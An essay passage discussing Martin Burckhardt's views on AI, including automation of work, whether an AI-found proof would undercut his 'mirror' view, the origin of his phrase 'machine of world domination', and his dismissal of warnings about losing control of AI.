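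That question doesn't depend on whether the machine thinks. People already act on answers from programs whose workings nobody can fully explain, and somebody has to decide when to trust those answers and who is responsible if they are wrong. The question is useful, but it doesn't replace the older one of whether the machine thinks.

In the 2025 lecture, Burckhardt says that computer-generated crowds have replaced the extras in historical films and that automation also threatens set designers, musicians and dubbing studios. He considers all this inevitable. He argues that once work has been digitized, it ends up in a "Museum of Work", because a program can repeat it anywhere and at any time. His example is a pianist who came into the studio in the early 1990s and played a piece by Schumann. Sensors recorded his finger movements, and after he left, the grand piano played the piece again without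 him.

The two positions fit together if Burckhardt means that computers replace people in particular kinds of work but don't replace the human being as such. He doesn't draw this distinction, and most people who worry about replacement are worried about their work. The pianist also shows a limit that Burckhardt passes over. The piano could repeat the performance only because somebody had given it first. (Another of his examples is simply wrong. He claims that Babbage's Analytical Engine put 10,000 French "calculation slaves" out of work, but Babbage never finished the machine.)

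A new mathematical proof is a harder test for Burckhardt's view, because there is no earlier performance to repeat. For example, an AI model might solve a problem that has been open for decades, and a proof checker, a program that verifies proofs step by step, might accept the solution.

Such a proof would be strong evidence against the "mediocre" self in the mirror, since an average of what people had written about an unsolved problem would only be another failed attempt. Burckhardt is right that language models work with probabilities, but a model can give a high probability to a sequence of steps that no person has written. Developers also train models to produce correct solutions, not only to imitate human texts. Transference could not explain such a proof either, because a proof checker tests the logic regardless of how anyone feels about the author, while Eliza's user supplied all the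 meaning in the conversation herself.

It would also show that a machine can replace specialists in finding the decisive idea, one of the hardest parts of their work. It wouldn't show that the model understands the problem as a mathematician does, or that it has any experience at all. People would still have posed the problem and judged it important. They would also want to know why the proof works, which may not be clear from a list of correct steps. Esposito's question would become more pressing, because mathematicians would have to learn from a machine whose reasoning they had not followed while it worked.

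### The machine of world domination

Burckhardt's term "Weltherrschaftsmaschine" (machine of world domination) is almost certainly not a warning about AI, though it sounds like one. In *Maschinendämmerung*, an essay on AI and the Enlightenment for the journal *Medienimpulse*, Hayner (2025) writes that the re-enchantment of the world now appears in the guise of the algorithmic "Weltherrschaftsmaschine". He credits the word to Burckhardt, citing *Philosophie der Maschine* (from page 167 onwards), which was published in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT was released.

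The English audio version of the book has a chapter with the matching title, "Machine of World Domination". According to the summary Burckhardt and Stanley published with it, the chapter is about the universal machine and how it subjects a society to a certain order. The chapter is set in medieval Europe, which they describe as already being the New World that it would later find in America.

*Die Fremde in uns* helps explain what this has to do with domination. Burckhardt writes there that the universal machine changed Gothic Europe in the form of the clock, money and central perspective. He links it to the willingness to go beyond one's own horizon, and contrasts Portugal's voyages with those of China. The Chinese sent out a splendid fleet between 1405 and 1430 to impress the barbarians. They then gave up seafaring, and by about 1500 they were threatening to execute anyone who built a ship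 with more than two masts. On this reading, the machine of world domination is a way of thinking that sent Europeans across the oceans, rather than a computer that seizes power.

Hayner added the adjective "algorithmic" to the phrase and used it for a different purpose. His essay draws on Theodor W. Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who feared that enlightened thought would end up only reproducing what already exists. Hayner argues that AI can never go beyond the existing world because it works by statistics on existing data. This is close to Burckhardt's man of the crowd, but Hayner draws a gloomier conclusion and looks to art for a different kind of intelligence. If a machine proved an open problem, that would cast as much doubt on Hayner's claim as on Burckhardt's mirror comparison.

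### Warnings about AI

Burckhardt doesn't consider the possible loss of control over AI a serious danger. The notice for *Post Mortem II* on *Ex nihilo* calls it an embarrassment of thought that leading figures in the field, such as Geoffrey Hinton, speak of a race towards the collapse of civilization. In his and Stanley's view, these figures overlook that the computer's intellectual roots go back to the eighteenth century. But a long history doesn't guarantee safety, because Hinton is concerned about what highly capable systems might do, and that doesn't depend on the date of Nollet's experiment.

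In *The Man of the Crowd* on Ex nihilo, Burckhardt treats talk of the end of humanity as a fallback for people whose attempts at "digital sovereignty" fail. He objects to limits on free speech online, which he says people justify with an idea of digital sovereignty inspired by Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who supported the Nazis. He considers this confusion far more dangerous than anything people fear from AI. No statement of his on AI regulation or AI companies has turned up.
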